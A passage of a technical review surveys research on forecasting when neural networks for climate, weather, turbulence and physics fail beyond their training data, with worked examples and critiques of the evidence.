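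Researchers compared up to 200 designs for a small network that predicts monthly rainfall from temperature, water vapour and the height of a pressure level. They trained each design on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one. They also trained each design on the years 1979 to 1988 and tested it on 2019 to 2025. In three of four regions, designs with smaller errors in the warmer season also had smaller errors in the later years.

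This baseline predictor needs no future simulation and no access to a network's internals. But each design was trained separately for the two tests, so the correlation can be used to choose a design, not to predict which of two networks with the same design will fail. The networks were also far simpler than ACE, and four decades of observed change is a much smaller shift than 4 K of warming. The correlation was unreliable where climate change had altered the inputs only slightly compared with the seasons, because the designs then performed too similarly under climate change.

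## Reading the internals of weather, climate and turbulence networks

Climate networks can also make a simulation crash or drift into unrealistic behaviour, and researchers have tried to predict these failures from the networks themselves. The networks they studied replace only one part of a climate model, such as its treatment of clouds. A network that is accurate on stored data can still fail inside the climate model, because its output changes the air it receives as input at the next step. Small errors can then build up until the simulation reaches conditions absent from the training data.

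### Forecasting a crash from small changes

Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, asked whether one can tell in advance which networks will do this. Their networks take the temperature and humidity at every height in a column of air and predict how much clouds and rain heat and moisten each height. The analysis has three steps:

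1. *Linear response.* Calculate how much each output changes when each input rises slightly, for example how the heating at 5 km changes when the air at 2 km becomes a little moister. These derivatives form a matrix.
2. *Coupling to waves.* Combine the matrix with simplified equations for gravity waves, in which buoyancy pushes displaced air back towards its original height. Rising air changes the temperature and humidity, the network responds with heating or cooling, and this strengthens or weakens the motion.
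3. *Growth.* The combined system has the form

dx/dt = T · x,

where x contains small departures from the normal humidity, temperature and vertical wind at every height. For waves with wavenumber k (2π divided by the wavelength), each eigenvalue λ of the matrix T belongs to one wave pattern. The pattern grows at the rate Re(λ) and travels at the speed −Im(λ)/k.

A wave with a growth rate of 1 per day becomes about 1,100 times as large in a week, while one with a rate of 0.001 per day grows by less than 1%. Brenowitz and colleagues linked crashes to growing waves that travel faster than 5 metres per second, and growing waves that stayed in place did not cause crashes.

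They first examined a network that had crashed a simulation after six days. Earlier work had shown that a version trained without upper-atmosphere temperature and humidity ran stably. To separate the effects of the two inputs, they set the corresponding entries of the response matrix to zero.

| Upper-atmosphere inputs kept | Fastest growing wave | Result in the climate model |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Crashed |
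| Humidity only | 50 m/s | Not run |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | Not run |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Stable |

The analysis fits both known results. It also implies that removing only one of the inputs would not prevent a crash, but Brenowitz and colleagues did not test this.

Brenowitz and colleagues tested a prediction about a second network, which had crashed every simulation within 15 days. Giving this network many noisy copies of each input and averaging the outputs should smooth its response. According to the wave analysis, the largest growth rate among the fast waves would fall from about 1 per day with 1% noise to about 0.001 per day with 25% noise, dropping especially sharply near 16%. They then ran the climate model from four starting states, with 128 noisy copies in every grid column. With 15% noise or less, no run lasted more than 21 days. With 20%, much longer runs became possible.

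This was a specific prediction that running the climate model could have proved wrong. However, it was about the effect of changing how the network is used, not how the unmodified network would behave. The analysis also started from the atmospheric conditions just before a known crash. Without averaging over noisy inputs, it produced growing waves that travelled faster than 300 metres per second for a network that had run stably for years, so it would have wrongly predicted instability.

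The linear response also doesn't identify what any part of the network computes, so it isn't a mechanistic explanation in the usual sense. Researchers could estimate it without access to the weights, by changing the inputs slightly and recording the outputs. It works here because an instability starts with small changes, which derivatives describe well. Brenowitz and colleagues suspect that the final blow-up happens later, when the network has to extrapolate, and the linear analysis doesn't cover that stage.

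### Networks that use too little of the column

Pahlavan, Hassanzadeh and Alexander (2024), in *On the importance of learning non-local dynamics for stable data-driven climate modeling*, predicted instability from a simpler property. They studied winds high above the equator that switch between eastward and westward in a cycle of about 28 months. Gravity waves rising from below drive the cycle, and the drag they exert at any height depends on the winds they passed through on the way up. Their networks predict this drag from the wind at every level of a single column.

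A network's *receptive field* is the number of input levels that can affect one output. Three successive filters that each span seven levels give a receptive field of 3 × 6 + 1 = 19, and three that each span 19 levels give 3 × 18 + 1 = 55. Two networks with these receptive fields, applied to a column of 35 levels, had the same number of parameters and were almost equally accurate on stored data, with an R² of about 0.99. Only the network with the larger receptive field produced a regular wind cycle throughout a 1,000-year simulation.

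This suggested that the receptive field has to cover the whole column. To test this, Pahlavan and colleagues trained 180 networks with receptive fields from 5 to 241, for columns of 11 to 179 levels. A network was stable only if its receptive field was larger than the number of levels. Error on stored data was a poor guide to stability, since networks with nearly identical errors could be stable or unstable.

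Like the C-RASP forecasts for transformers, this forecast comes from the design of the network and the structure of the task, so it is the same for two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. To tell such networks apart, Pahlavan and colleagues offer the *effective receptive field*, which uses the trained weights to measure how strongly each input level affects an output. In the network with the smaller receptive field, winds below 27.5 km had no effect on the predicted drag at 34 km, although in the simulation they should. Pahlavan and colleagues used this measure to explain the behaviour of a few networks, not to predict which of several networks with the same design would fail.

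A narrower receptive field can improve a network's predictions. Mahesh and colleagues corrected an emulator's rainfall predictions by making each one depend on only a small patch of the globe. A forecaster therefore has to know both how much of the input the network uses and how far apart cause and effect are in the physical process.

### Filters and the choice of layer to retrain

Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*, looked more closely at the trained weights of networks that estimate the effect of eddies too small for a simulation's grid. Networks trained on one turbulent flow produced the wrong distribution of energy across large and small eddies when used for another. The researchers tested three changes of flow, including one in which the Reynolds number, which is higher in more turbulent flows, rose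 from 1,000 to 100,000.

Retraining part of the network on a tenth as much data from the new flow corrected the problem. In all three cases, the best single layer to retrain was the second of 11, although the usual advice is to retrain the layers nearest the output. When the shift was from decaying turbulence to turbulence kept going by an outside force, retraining the tenth layer was no better than leaving the network unchanged.

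To explain this, Subel and colleagues analysed the network's filters, which are small grids of weights that combine neighbouring values:

1. They used a Fourier transform to calculate how much each filter strengthens or weakens patterns of different sizes. For example, a filter that averages five neighbouring values leaves a constant field unchanged, but reduces one that alternates between 1 and −1 to a fifth of its strength. This is a low-pass filter, because it keeps broad patterns and removes fine ones.
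2. They compared the filters before and after retraining. Only a few had changed much. In the second layer, several filters that had done little became low-pass filters. The tenth layer did not learn clear low-pass filters.
3. They compared these changes with the flows. The correct output differed at large scales in all three cases, so the network needed new low-pass filters.

This explanation depends on retraining the network first, so it can't help researchers choose which layer to retrain. Subel and colleagues also propose two checks that researchers can run before retraining. One compares the sizes of the patterns in the old and new flows. The other changes a layer's weights in random directions and measures the error on data from the new flow. If the error stays low and changes smoothly, the layer should be easy to retrain.

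The second layer did better on this check than the deepest layers, but Subel and colleagues already knew which layers had worked, and they did not use the checks to choose a layer for a fourth flow. The comparison also leaves out the seventh layer, which was the worst one to retrain for the higher Reynolds number. Even a successful check would predict which repair works, not how the original network fails, and it would not require anyone to interpret the filters.

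Pahlavan, Hassanzadeh and Alexander (2023) used the same filter analysis in an earlier study of the equatorial winds, *Explainable Offline-Online Training of Neural Networks for Parameterizations*. They trained one network on 100 years of simulated data and another on 18 consecutive months. The second produced unrealistic winds until they retrained two of its 12 layers, chosen by trial and error. After retraining, its mix of filters was closer to that of the network trained on 100 years.

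A simpler explanation is that the 18 months of training data do not cover a full 28-month cycle. When Pahlavan and colleagues instead used 72 weeks of data spaced a month apart, covering almost three cycles, the network produced accurate winds without retraining.

Filter types may also reveal little about which physics a network has learned. *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (2025) reports that most filters in the second layer of its networks were low-pass or high-pass. The filters' general behaviour was largely the same whether or not the turbulence in the training data had a preferred direction, and did not by itself distinguish between physical systems.

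### Features inside weather models

Researchers have recently begun applying sparse autoencoders to networks that forecast the whole atmosphere. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) studied GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the weather six hours ahead and repeats this step for longer forecasts. They trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on the eighth of GraphCast's 16 processing layers. Some features followed the time of day or the season, and others followed the extent of sea ice, which is not among the model's inputs.

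One feature tracked tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. F1 combines the share of flagged locations that are in cyclones with the share of cyclone locations flagged, and a perfect score is 1. MacMillan and Ouellette then multiplied the feature's activation by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Raising the activation strengthened the predicted storm, and lowering it weakened the storm. Wind and pressure around the eye stayed in the balance that physics requires when the factor was moderate, but the storm grew out of control at the highest factor.

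As a baseline, MacMillan and Ouellette trained autoencoders on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. These also produced features with daily and seasonal cycles, so finding such cycles does not show that the model learned them. The most active features in the random copy mainly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those in the trained model looked much more like weather patterns. This comparison was qualitative, and a stricter one would find the best cyclone feature in the random copy and compare its score with 0.48.

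Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, checked whether the cyclone feature depends on which autoencoder is used. They trained five autoencoders with different random seeds on every layer of GraphCast and compared their features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. At the eighth layer, the best feature's median F1 score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five autoencoders. In deeper layers, the best features matched where a cyclone would be six hours later more closely than where it currently was, as expected if those layers hold part of the forecast.

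Information about a cyclone's intensity was spread across many more features than information about its position. Liu and colleagues calculated an effective number of features for each property, which would be 10 if ten features contributed equally, and found 18.5 for position and 703 for intensity. The best cyclone feature was only weakly active early in Hurricane Dorian's life, even though the cyclone already existed. Liu and colleagues did not change any activations, so their results show which features accompany cyclones but not whether GraphCast uses them.

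*Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) studied SONNY, a smaller weather model, using an autoencoder that learns a separate response curve for each feature. One feature was most active over western Europe during the June 2019 heatwave. Adding this feature's direction to the model's activations raised the average European temperature in a 24-hour forecast by up to 1.42 K, and by more than 3 K in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula.

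Cheon compared this autoencoder with a standard one, whose closest feature was centred over the Middle East. That comparison shows how well each method finds features, but not whether the heatwave direction has a special effect, which would require adding random directions of the same size. The almost perfectly linear rise in temperature is also weak evidence, because small enough changes along many directions could produce a roughly linear response. Cheon also describes a circuit leading to the heatwave feature, but the evidence is that features in an early layer correlate with that feature.

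Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, present software for exploring activations on a map. A user selects a region, and the software finds the directions in which activations vary most there. In GraphCast, one direction resembled the humidity pattern and another followed low-pressure troughs. Tempest and colleagues offer these examples as hypotheses for later quantitative tests.

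None of these four studies tests its features in a warmer climate or on storms stronger than those in the model's training data. The closest case is the 2019 heatwave, which broke records and occurred after the years in SONNY's training data. But Cheon studied how the feature changes the forecast and did not use it to predict the size of SONNY's error.

### A test with unprecedented cyclones

Cyclones stronger than any in the training data would make a good test because there is already evidence that weather models can fail to predict extreme events. MacMillan and Ouellette cite a 2025 study of such cyclones by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues as part of that evidence. An account of how a model represents cyclones internally should let us predict when it will fail and how large the error will be.

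The experiment needs a model trained without the strongest cyclones, so that real storms with known outcomes can serve as unprecedented ones. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train several copies of the model that differ only in their random seed, and check that they forecast ordinary weather equally well.
2. Using only storms of the strengths included in training, find the directions that represent intensity. Measure how their activations change as storms strengthen, and how changing them affects the predicted wind and pressure.
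3. Before running any copy on the withheld storms, write down the error expected for each storm and rank the copies by expected accuracy.
4. Run the forecasts and score the predictions.

Suppose the strongest storm in training has a central pressure of 950 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm), and the intensity directions stop responding at about 960. The researcher would predict that the model will forecast roughly 960 for a storm that reaches 920. If the activations keep rising but later layers stop responding to them, the prediction would be similar, but the explanation and the likely remedy would differ. GraphCast's runaway version of Ida suggests that its later layers can at least strengthen a storm well beyond its normal forecast. Intensity has an effective number of 703 features, which suggests that a single cyclone feature will not be enough for this kind of prediction.

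The forecasts would have to beat two simple baselines. One assumes that the model never predicts a storm stronger than the strongest in its training data. The other measures how the model's error grows with intensity among weaker storms and extends the trend. Both could estimate the average error well, but they would barely distinguish copies that have the same training data and nearly equal errors on weaker storms, so ranking the copies is the harder test. Repeating the analysis with random directions and with an untrained network would show whether any success depends on what the model has learned about cyclones. The autoencoder would also have to be trained without the withheld storms, because its features could otherwise contain information that a forecaster would not have.

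## Physics-informed and equation-learning models beyond their training range

For many physical systems, researchers know the governing equation and can calculate the right answer at any time or place, so they can measure a network's errors outside its training range. They can also train the network to obey the equation, but networks trained this way often don't extrapolate well.

### How the equation enters training

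A physics-informed neural network takes a place x and a time t, and outputs an estimate ũ(x, t) of some quantity, such as the temperature along a metal rod. Its training loss has two parts:

L = α · (data error) + β · (equation error).

The data error measures how far the output is from known values, usually the starting state and the values at the ends of the rod. The numbers α and β set the weight of each part. For the equation error, write the equation as u_t + N(u) = 0, where u_t is the rate of change over time and N(u) stands for all the other terms. Software differentiates the network's output and checks the equation at n sampled points:

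equation error = (1/n) · Σᵢ |ũ_t(xᵢ, tᵢ) + N(ũ)(xᵢ, tᵢ)|².

If a physics-informed network is trained on times from 0 to 0.5, its loss includes no term for t = 0.8. For example, the equation u_t = −u with a starting value of 1 has the solution e^(−t). A network that follows this curve until t = 0.5 and then stays flat at about 0.61 has almost no loss, even though the correct value at t = 0.8 is about 0.45 and the flat curve violates the equation there by about 0.61. The equation influences the network's later output only indirectly, through weights fitted to earlier times.

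### When the mix of frequencies changes

In *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023) studied why these networks fail to extrapolate for some equations and not for others. They trained networks on times from 0 to 0.5 and tested them on times up to 1. Errors became large for the Burgers equation, which describes a fluid that forms steep fronts, and for the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes two materials separating. For a diffusion equation and a diffusion-reaction equation, the networks stayed close to the correct solution. Once a network was accurate in its training range, adding layers, neurons, samples or training time had little effect on its accuracy outside that range.

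Earlier researchers had suspected high frequencies. Any pattern along a rod is a sum of waves, from broad ones (low frequencies) to fine ones (high frequencies), and neural networks tend to learn the broad ones more easily. Fesser and colleagues found three kinds of evidence against this suspicion. Most of the extrapolation error was in the low frequencies. A type of network designed to learn high frequencies did no better on the Burgers equation, with errors of 0.54 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 for the ordinary network. They also constructed equations with the solution

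u(x, t) = e^(−t) · Σⱼ sin(jx)/j, for j from 1 to K,

and the networks extrapolated well even when a large K added many high frequencies.

All the waves in this solution shrink at the same rate, so their proportions never change. In the Burgers and Allen–Cahn solutions the proportions do change, which Fesser and colleagues call a *spectral shift*. They measure it with the Weighted Wasserstein-Fourier distance:

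1. At each time, find the amplitude of every frequency in the solution and divide by the total, so that the shares add up to 1.
2. For a time s inside the training range and a time t outside it, calculate the running totals of the shares, F_s and F_t. The distance between the two times is W(s, t) = Σₖ |F_s(k) − F_t(k)|.
3. Add up the distances for all such pairs, giving more weight to times that are close together:

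WWF = Σ_s Σ_t (T + s − t) · W(s, t),

where T is the last time tested.

Suppose a solution has three frequencies, with amplitudes 8, 2 and 0 at s = 0.4 and 2, 2 and 1 at t = 0.9. Their shares of the total amplitude are 0.8, 0.2 and 0 at s, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 at t. The running totals of these shares are 0.8, 1 and 1 at s, and 0.4, 0.8 and 1 at t. W is the sum of the gaps between the running totals, 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6. With T = 1 the weight is 0.5, so this pair adds 0.3 to the sum. If the amplitudes had halved to 4, 1 and 0, the pair would add nothing, because the shares would be the same at both times.

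Fesser and colleagues trained networks on 50 versions of the Burgers equation with different viscosities and 50 versions of the Allen–Cahn equation. In both families, errors were larger when distances were larger. They then tested two more complex cases. They expected poor extrapolation on the nonlinear Schrödinger equation because it has a spectral shift, and the relative errors reached 0.94 for the real part of the solution and 4.27 for the imaginary part. The Beltrami flow, a three-dimensional fluid flow with a known solution, has no spectral shift, and its errors were between 0.006 and 0.013.

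Both predictions were correct, though two yes-or-no predictions could easily be right by chance. Factors other than spectral shift also affect the extrapolation error. When Fesser and colleagues made all the waves in a solution shrink faster, the error rose even though the spectral distance stayed at zero. *An extrapolation-driven network architecture for physics-informed deep learning* (2024) links weak extrapolation to a simpler property, how fast the solution changes over time outside the training range.

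Both predictors describe the solution, not the network's internals, so they give the same forecast for every network trained on the same equation. Calculating the distance also requires the solution at the later times, and anyone who has that solution doesn't need the network. The idea is more useful when theory, or a similar equation that someone has already solved, shows whether the mix of frequencies will change.

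### Remedies and what they add to the training range

To reduce these errors, Fesser and colleagues trained a network on several related equations, such as the Burgers equation at three viscosities. They then froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on a new viscosity, using only times up to t = 0.5. The table shows relative errors after t = 0.5.

| First stage of training | Burgers | Schrödinger, real part | Schrödinger, imaginary part |
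|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.383 | 0.944 | 4.276 |
| Related equations, times up to 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.630 | 2.963 |
| Related equations, times up to 1 | 0.072 | 0.423 | 2.074 |

The largest reduction, reported as 82%, required training on the related equations at the later times, so those times were new only for the last equation. Without the later times in training, the reduction was 51%. The Schrödinger errors remained severe, given that an output of zero everywhere would have a relative error of 1. The method did not help with the diffusion-reaction equation or the Beltrami flow, which have no spectral shift. This fits the explanation, although the errors there were already small.

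In *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025) used the fact that one can check whether a network satisfies an equation at any point without knowing the solution. After training a network on times up to 0.5, they checked it at 4,000 points, chose the 80 where it violated the equation most, and retrained the last layer on those. The best results came from choosing points only between 0.5 and 0.8. They also adjusted the function that the last layer's neurons apply to their inputs. Between 0.8 and 1, the relative error fell from 0.20 to 0.12 for the Allen–Cahn equation, from 0.15 to 0.08 for the Korteweg–de Vries equation for water waves, and from 0.09 to 0.06 for the Burgers equation. The new points also bring the training range closer to the test range, so a network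 trained on times up to 0.8 from the start would be a natural baseline.

*Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) traces one failure to the network's architecture. The researchers trained the network on a diffusion problem at dimensionless times between 0.001 and 0.009. After a targeted change to the architecture, R² was 0.9997 at time 0.0009 but 0.959 at 0.00075, so accuracy still declined further from the training range. The researchers detected the failure by comparing the network with the exact solution, and diagnosed it afterwards.

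Increasing a model's capacity doesn't necessarily improve its predictions beyond the training range. *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators* (2026) tested Fourier neural operators, which are networks that transform the frequencies of an input to produce a whole solution. On a wave equation with input frequencies absent from training, errors rose across the middle and high frequencies. Increasing the number of frequencies the network keeps, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, made these errors worse.

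### A forecast from a learned function

Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, forecast errors from the trained model itself. They studied the Poisson equation, which gives, for example, the steady temperature that a pattern of heating produces. One can split the heating into basic patterns, each with a number λ that is larger for finer patterns. The correct solution divides the strength of each pattern by its λ. Their model learns a function h(λ) that should equal 1/λ, and its squared error on an input is

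Σᵢ λᵢ · (1/λᵢ − h(λᵢ))² · fᵢ²,

where fᵢ is the strength of pattern i in the input. (This measures errors in the slope of the solution.)

Suppose there are two patterns, with λ = 1 and λ = 4, and the model has learned h(1) = 1 correctly but h(4) = 0.15 instead of 0.25. If the training inputs have strengths of 1 and 0.1 in these patterns, the squared error is 4 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0004, so the error is 0.02. For a new input with strengths of 0.1 and 1, the formula predicts an error of 0.2, ten times as large.

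In four experiments with different shifts, the forecasts consistently tracked the error, while measures that ignored the particular input could be misleading. This agreement was almost guaranteed because the formula is an exact identity. Using the formula also requires knowing that the right function is 1/λ, and someone who knows that could replace h with it. The result shows that one can forecast a model's error from its internals when the model consists of one readable function, but it applies only to a narrow class of equations and a model built for them.

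### Straight lines outside the data

For some ordinary networks, it is also possible to forecast the shape of the output far from the training data. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. With one input x and one hidden layer, the network computes

f(x) = c + Σᵢ vᵢ · max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ).

Each unit bends the graph at one point. To the right of the last bend, the graph is a straight line, and its slope can be calculated from the weights as the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the units with positive wᵢ.

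This alone doesn't rule out many bends outside the training range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that after ordinary training, the slope of an extremely wide network with one hidden layer approaches a constant along any direction from the origin, and the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the distance. In experiments with networks of various widths and depths, a straight line fitted the outputs outside the training range with an R² above 0.99 every time.

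Suppose such a network learns x² from inputs between −2 and 2. If it continues along the tangent at x = 2, it will output 12 instead of 16 at x = 4, and 36 instead of 100 at x = 10. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The networks did extrapolate linear functions, provided the training data covered every direction from the origin. The earlier example with two equal inputs would not meet this condition because its data cover only one line.

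The straight lines do no harm if the network has to learn only linear steps. One example is finding the shortest route through a road network. The standard algorithm repeatedly updates the distance to each junction:

new distance to u = min over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u).

If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the trained part only has to add two numbers. With routes of 3 + 4 and 2 + 9, the shortest is 7, and if every road is ten times longer, the same calculation gives 70. If the architecture instead sums the outputs from each node's neighbours, the trained part has to approximate the minimum, which is not linear. In the experiments, networks with the built-in minimum extrapolated much better.

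Changing the inputs can also improve predictions beyond the training range. Networks that predict how bodies move under gravity failed on unfamiliar masses and distances when their inputs were masses, positions and velocities. They did better when Xu and colleagues supplied the gravitational term, mass divided by squared distance, as an input. Rescaling humidity similarly helped climate networks by accounting for a known nonlinear relationship before the data reached the network.

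Except for the slope calculation, these forecasts come from the architecture and the task. They also depend on the type of unit. The straight-line result does not apply to most of the physics-informed networks above, because they use smooth tanh units, which level off for large inputs.

### A formula that did better than its network

If a network has learned a physical law, writing that law as a formula might give better predictions far from its training data. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues extracted formulas from graph networks, an approach called symbolic distillation. One function in these networks computes a "message" for each pair of objects. The network then adds up the messages that reach an object, much as physicists add up the forces on it, and a second function turns the sum into a prediction.

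The method trains the network with a penalty that keeps the messages simple. A search program then looks for short formulas that reproduce each internal function, and the researchers join these formulas and refit their constants to the training data. In simulations with known forces, this often recovered the right law, such as the force of a spring. But success depended on the training method. With one kind of penalty, the messages matched the true forces almost perfectly for springs but hardly at all for electric charges.

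Cranmer and colleagues then applied the method to a problem without a known formula, using a simulation with 215,854 clumps of dark matter. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around a clump is, from the properties of that clump and its neighbours. The extracted formula was

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇),

where δᵢ is the excess density, Mᵢ is the clump's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance to neighbour j, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. To test extrapolation, they removed the densest 20% of cases and repeated the whole process. The search found the same form of equation.

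| Average error | Training data | Densest 20%, absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula fitted the training data less well but was far more accurate on the denser regions. It has only seven constants, so it can't fit as many accidental details. This result is good evidence for the formula as a description of dark matter, although the test covers only one dataset and one shift. A useful baseline would be the best hand-designed formula, refitted to the same reduced data.

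The formula is less successful as a description of the network, whose error on the dense regions was about 59% higher than the formula's. A forecast of the network's performance based on the formula would have been much too optimistic. Refitting the constants to the data probably widened the gap, because it fitted the formula to the simulation instead of the network. Simplified copies of the bracket models also diverged from the originals under shift.

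### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a known physical law in a network with no physics built in. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the model relied on this law, it should be easy to adapt to output forces. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on 1% of the forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on force strengths from 10,000 systems and used a search program to find a formula for its outputs on each of five samples. The five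 formulas were all different, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

These results show that near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that a model will apply the underlying law to a new task, but they don't show that the model contains five laws. A search program returns a formula for any set of numbers, so the strange formulas may only reflect badly fitted outputs. The experiment also tests how the model adapts to new training, which depends on the training method as well as on what the model already computes. Vafa and colleagues chose a behavioural test because the internals of large models are hard to understand and may not reveal how a model will behave on new data. In the board game Othello, models that did better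 on a related behavioural test also adapted better to new questions about the board.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure partly to how the orbit model receives its data. The model divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gives each bin a random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions are unrelated at first. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86, and a model can't calculate accurate distances or forces without accurate positions.

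Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on simpler orbits with continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could use:

| Past positions available | Probe for force, R² | Probe for the shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

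The researchers conclude that the model given a short history computes forces, as Newton did, while the one given a long history fits an ellipse, as Kepler did. The ellipse model made more accurate long-range predictions.

The evidence for the force model is weaker than the 0.999 suggests. For short time steps, the acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)².

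A linear probe can recover the direction and strength of the pull from a model that accurately predicts the next position from the last two, whether or not the model uses force as an intermediate step. Changing the activations and checking the predicted orbit would be a better test of whether it does.

Liu and colleagues speculate that the force model would generalise better to situations far from its training data. Researchers could check this by testing both kinds of model on a planet that gets pushed into a new orbit. A model that computes force from the last two positions should follow the new orbit almost immediately, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions should make errors until its history no longer includes positions from the old orbit.

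### Testing which built-in property helps

Some researchers build physical laws into the architecture instead of hoping that a network will learn them. A *Hamiltonian neural network* learns a single function H(q, p), the energy of a system with position q and momentum p, and derives the motion from it:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For a simple spring, H = p²/2 + q²/2, so the position q changes at the rate p and the momentum p changes at the rate −q. The energy H stays constant as the spring moves. Hamiltonian neural networks extrapolate much better than ordinary networks that learn the rates of change directly, and people often attributed this to energy conservation.

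In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes separately on simulated pendulums, predicting motion over periods 20 times longer than those in training. A Hamiltonian network conserves the energy function it has learned, which can differ from the true energy. When their errors in predicted motion were equal, Hamiltonian and ordinary networks violated true energy conservation by about the same amount.

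Another candidate was symplectic structure, a property of the equations above that preserves areas in the space of positions and momenta. Gruver and colleagues trained ordinary networks with a penalty for violating it, but this did not meaningfully improve long-range predictions, even when the networks almost satisfied the property.

The simpler assumption that velocity determines how position changes helped most. With this built in, the network only has to learn the acceleration. Ordinary networks given this assumption performed nearly as well as Hamiltonian networks, and matched them on some systems. Hamiltonian networks kept an advantage on systems described by angles, where the energy is a much simpler function to learn than the acceleration.

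These explanations also have different implications for systems that lose energy to friction. If the advantage came from energy conservation, it should disappear in those systems. The assumption about velocity still holds there, and networks that used it, with far fewer parameters, predicted such systems as well as Hamiltonian networks extended to handle outside forces. Standard Hamiltonian networks did poorly because they can't represent the loss of energy. In climate emulators, too, an energy constraint made no clear difference when the sea was warmer. Gruver and colleagues reached their explanation by changing one assumption at a time and retraining, without interpreting the weights of any trained network.
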